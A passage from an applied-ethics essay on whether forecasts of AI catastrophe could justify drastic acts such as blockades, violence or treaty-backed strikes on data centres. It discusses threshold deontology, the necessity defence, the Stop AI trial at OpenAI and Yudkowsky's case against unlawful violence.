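A simple version gives extra weight to harm that one inflicts on innocent people. If all the harm from the drastic act counts double, the credence needed for the act to beat the measured step rises from 0.45 to 0.95. If the harm counts triple, no credence is high enough. But if the threatened loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, a credence of about 0.15 is enough even with the triple weight.

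Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Alexander (2000) pointed out an odd result in *Deontology at the Threshold*. Suppose one may kill an innocent person to save 1,000 people but not to save 999. If 999 people are in danger, someone could make the killing permissible by endangering one more person and then saving all 1,000. Threshold deontologists can reasonably reply that many sensible distinctions have blurred edges. But a blurred threshold means that two people who both accept the view can disagree about an air strike and have no way to settle it.

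### How each view handles uncertainty

Consequentialists can use expected value to choose between acts when the results are uncertain. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, imagined a doctor with three drugs for a skin complaint. The first will relieve it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first drug, although it is certain not to give the best result. Similarly, the measured step never turns out to have been the best act, but it is often the best choice given what is known beforehand.

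It is difficult to settle whose probabilities should be used to decide whether an emergency justifies breaking the rules. If the actor's own estimate is sufficient, the most overconfident people have the widest permission to harm others. Consequentialists can require that the estimate fit the evidence, but then a calculation that convinces only the person who made it is not enough to justify the action.

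Absolutists have a harder problem, because they have to say how likely an act must be to break the rule before it is forbidden. If any chance is too much, almost nothing is allowed, since even a police officer who shoots a gunman might be mistaken about him. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider an absolutist who sets a limit on that probability. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The absolutist thinks shooting the skier is right if he intends to kill them and wrong if he is innocent.

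Suppose an absolutist theory permits shooting a skier who threatens ten people only if the chance that he is innocent is no more than 5%. Two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The theory permits each shot considered separately. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 8%, so the theory forbids shooting both.

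A government could face the same puzzle if it allowed itself to bomb any data centre with less than a 5% chance of being occupied. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that deontologists should consider each person's claim separately and not add up the risks. This removes the contradiction and fits the thought that people have rights as individuals. But a government that bombed a hundred buildings, each with a 4% chance of being occupied, would stay within the limit every time and have a 98% chance of killing someone.

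Many absolutists forbid only intended killing and allow deaths that are a foreseen side effect, provided the good done is proportionate to the harm. The deaths of technicians in an attack on a data centre might fall under this exception, because the attackers intend to destroy the machines. But an absolutist who uses the exception must still weigh probabilities and losses to judge whether the attack is proportionate.

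Threshold deontologists must decide whether the threshold refers to the lives an act will save or to the lives it is expected to save. People rarely know how many lives an act will save. If they use the expected number, a tiny chance of an enormous loss can override the rule. Even if each death caused by a drastic act counts a thousandfold, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a quadrillion deaths would justify killing almost 1,000 people. A threshold for the stakes therefore needs a separate minimum probability to protect against fanaticism.

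### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a political community may deliberately attack civilians only in the rare case of a "supreme emergency," a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an exceptional kind, such as enslavement or massacre. On his account, a country about to lose an ordinary war may not bomb its enemy's cities, and neither may one that faces a monstrous enemy but has other ways to win.

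Walzer applied this to the British bombing of German cities. He thought it defensible while Britain stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and had no other means of attack. In his view, the justification lapsed once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany was no longer likely to win, but most of the bombing came after that. He also thought that leaders who break the rule in a real emergency still do wrong and should bear the guilt for it.

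Human extinction easily meets the test of magnitude. Whether a forecast meets the test of imminence should depend on whether this is the last good chance to act, rather than on how soon the harm would come. Suppose astronomers calculate that an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years and that only a launch this month can deflect it. That is already an emergency. But if a launch in five years would work just as well, there is no emergency yet, however bad the impact would be.

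The asteroid example shows that a forecast can qualify as an emergency. The astronomers can check one another's calculations, and the orbit fixes the deadline. Forecasts of AI catastrophe currently lack both checkable calculations and a fixed deadline, and informed people disagree widely about the date and the harm. No one has shown that an air strike would work this year but fail next year. Tests of a particular machine might one day supply that evidence.

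People who followed Walzer's standard would miss a danger that showed no clear sign until it was too late. Walzer did not demand certainty, and he described the decision to bomb as a wager. But he had in mind a wager against an enemy that had already conquered most of Europe, so the existence of the danger was not in doubt.

International lawyers use a comparable test for striking first. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an attack could be justified only by a necessity "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that had debated a forecast for several years would find it difficult to claim that it had no time to deliberate.

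### The necessity defence

Criminal law has its own exception for emergencies. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard commits no crime, because the harm avoided is greater than the damage to the door. In California, defendants who plead necessity must prove that it is more likely than not that

1. they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil,
2. they had no adequate legal alternative,
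3. the act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided,
4. they actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm,
5. a reasonable person would have believed this too, and
6. they had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

An expected-value calculation bears mainly on the third condition. A defendant could satisfy it and still lose on any of the others.

Courts have been especially reluctant to extend the necessity defence to killing. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two English sailors adrift in a lifeboat killed a dying cabin boy, and they and a third man ate him. The men would probably have starved otherwise, so an expected-value calculation arguably favoured the killing. The court still convicted the two sailors of murder, and asked who was to judge whose life should be sacrificed. The Crown then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison,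 recognising their desperation while leaving the rule intact.

### The chained doors at OpenAI

Activists tried to use the necessity defence after an anti-AI protest in San Francisco. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development, chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, one of them claims a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chains.

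Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, was the first to stand trial. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to help show the danger. A judge quashed the subpoena, but Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her.

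In 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the interference count because of First Amendment issues. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. She began her sentence on 14 August, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI.

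The necessity defence therefore failed, but it is less clear at which stage. A judge can keep necessity from the jury if the evidence for it is too thin. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jury was not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that jurors heard the argument. Neither the prosecutor's statement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions a ruling on the defence.

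Kaufmyn's conduct easily met some of the conditions. She had not created the danger, and she appears to have sincerely believed in it. The blockade did little harm because, as KQED notes, it took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Padlocking a closed office is a mild example of the threat to public safety that the prosecutor complained of.

The emergency is harder to establish. Nine months after the blockade, Kaufmyn told reporters there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Even if she was right, a danger that may arrive in three years leaves time for lawful action. The group could have protested on the sidewalk or worked through city politics. After the verdict, she said the group was turning to City Hall because it was legislators who needed to stop the companies.

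The weakest part of the protesters' necessity defense was the claim that the blockade would help prevent the harm they feared. Russell's testimony could help to show that a reasonable person would fear AI, but not that a reasonable person would think locking an empty building on a Saturday was necessary to prevent extinction. The protesters could answer that the blockade was meant to win attention, and it did, but American courts have generally refused to count publicity towards a necessity defense. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court considered the case of protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that necessity can never excuse breaking one law to protest against a different law or policy, partly because such a protest is unlikely to prevent the harm by itself and people can always petition Congress.

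This refusal can conflict with expected value. With one unit of harm from the blockade and a credence of 0.5 in the forecast, the blockade in the worked case would be worthwhile if its publicity prevented just over 0.2% of the loss, and nobody could rule that out. But people with almost any grave cause could make a similar claim, including those on opposite sides of the same question, and courts that accepted it would have to judge the political dispute behind each trespass before they could convict.

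A conviction doesn't settle whether the protest was morally justified. In the tradition of civil disobedience, people break a law openly and accept the punishment, as Kaufmyn did. Holdo (2026) writes in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that many people feel she did what every citizen should be doing. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who found it farcical that she went to jail while AI executives who warn of extinction did not. Tegmark's comparison is a good argument for regulating the companies, but it doesn't show that chaining their doors reduced the danger.

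Who bears the harm also matters. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old who on 2 December was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. His strike may be unwise and could kill him, but he chose that risk for himself. A blockade places a small burden on other people, while an act of violence may kill someone who never agreed to the risk.

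### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home, and the authorities filed a criminal complaint against a suspect. Leaders of the movement against superintelligence again urged their followers not to use violence. Stop AI had already shown some willingness to police its own members. KQED reports that in November 2025 the group publicly warned that a co-founder might obtain a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

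In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argued that unlawful violence wouldn't prevent AI from killing everyone, so it makes no difference how sure anyone is of the danger. He was answering some commentators who treated the attack as the natural result of believing that AI could kill everyone, because they thought a believer ought to be willing to do anything when the stakes are that high. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, so nobody with a sick child asks how certain the diagnosis must be before they start killing puppies.

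His reason is that everyone involved in building AI is replaceable. If one executive stopped, the company would appoint another. If one company closed, its researchers would move to its competitors, which would buy the chips it had planned to use. If one country banned the work, it could continue in another. He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success is worth something. Closing one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but he argues that stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

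He sets effectiveness at zero in the threshold formula, so no credence is high enough. He also thinks violence backfires because a movement that uses it loses the sympathy of the public and politicians. There is some evidence for this. *Social Movement Strategy (Nonviolent vs. Violent) and the Garnering of Third-Party Support* (Orazani and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments in which people read about protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect. This suggests that movements that use violence miss a chance to gain support rather than suffer great damage, though ratings in an experiment are a poor guide to what governments will do.

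### Lawful force and the proposed treaty

Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence to be backed by force. He distinguishes lawful from unlawful force by whether people can predict and avoid it. In a country that works well, only a few authorities use violence, and people who learn and follow their rules can expect to be left alone. Even if a law is unjust, people can plan their lives around it, but they can't plan around strangers who may at any time calculate that they must attack.

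Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty, of which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a draft. Governments would move the expensive chips used to train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres that could operate only under international supervision. If a country built an unsupervised data centre, the treaty powers would first demand that the country close it. If diplomacy failed, they would destroy the site with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky would do this even to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He doubts it would retaliate, but he doesn't think fear of retaliation should stop the strike. He wants governments to announce all this plainly, because countries have blundered into wars by misreading warnings.

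One reader questioned whether lawful force and state force are the same thing. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, it could claim to be defending rules that the king was breaking, while many governments use violence capriciously. The point is sound, and it suggests that whether force is predictable matters more than whether the state uses it. But it does little to justify a lone attacker, whose victims can't predict or avoid the violence.

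### Is violence wrong only because it fails?

Readers of the essay asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism if it worked. He denied having said so, and pointed to his earlier argument that people judge their own exceptions too leniently. But the essay's reliance on ineffectiveness is a weakness, because an attack may still be very slightly effective, and vast enough stakes can then give it a positive expected value, as with the lone saboteur of a data centre. The argument therefore also needs the claim that violence does the cause more harm than good, or that it is wrong even if it helps.

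Both claims are plausible. The people in the house have a right not to be attacked, however replaceable one of them is. Yudkowsky's defenders add that someone contemplating murder has probably stopped listening to moral appeals, so an argument that violence would be futile may persuade them when a moral one would not. That explains why he stressed futility, but a person who wants to know what is right still needs the moral argument.

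One can also argue for rules that hold even when a calculation seems to favour breaking them. In the worked case, the drastic act has a higher expected value than carrying on only at a credence above 0.20. So if fewer than one in five of the people convinced they should act were right, a rule against ever acting would do better than letting each of them decide, even though it would sometimes forbid an act that would have helped.

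A firm rule also lets people trust one another. If a movement's opponents know that its members refrain from violence only while their estimates weigh against it, the opponents have to worry each time the estimates change. They will hire guards, work in secret and refuse to negotiate. A movement that wants rival governments to sign a treaty has to avoid this. The harm arises even if no member ever attacks anyone, so it doesn't appear in a calculation about any single act.

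This doesn't prove that the rule has no exceptions. A person living under a murderous dictatorship may have no law to rely on, and most people would allow violent resistance there. The case for an exception is far weaker where courts and elections still work and the danger is only a forecast.

### What if the treaty fails?

Another critic agreed that attacks on AI researchers are wrong and stupid, but denied that international law can prevent extinction. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded it. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons, then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The critic also thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Both sides in the Cold War expected to lose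 a nuclear war, while many leaders believe the first to build a superintelligence will win. Enriching uranium takes large, distinctive plants, but better algorithms might let a country train a dangerous system on ordinary computers.

Defenders of the treaty reply that 21 years passed between North Korea's signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test, which is a long delay for a determined government. They doubt that scattered ordinary computers could match a modern data centre, since the chips have to exchange data quickly. They also think that leaders who believed a superintelligence might kill them too would be more willing to enforce a treaty. The last reply is partly circular, because getting leaders to believe this is the hardest step.

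An unreliable treaty can still be worth trying. Suppose that a treaty, like the measured step, costs 10 and would prevent 30% of the loss if it held. At a credence of 0.5, it beats carrying on if it has more than about a 7% chance of holding. The critic's most serious claim is that a broken treaty is worse than none, because careful developers would stop while ruthless governments continued. If a broken treaty would increase the loss by 10%, the required chance rises to 30%. Reasonable people could put the treaty's chance of holding above or below 30%, so its value depends on inspections good enough to catch cheats. But even if the treaty had no chance of holding, private violence would be no more effective.

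Enforcement raises the moral problem again. The threat of an air strike deters only if governments are ready to carry it out, even if the strike then looks likely to do more harm than good. A strike announced in advance is predictable, and the government that owns the data centre can avoid it by shutting the centre down. But a technician on the night shift can't make that decision and may never have heard the warning. Giving people time to leave the building would answer much of this objection, although the owners could use that time to move their chips.
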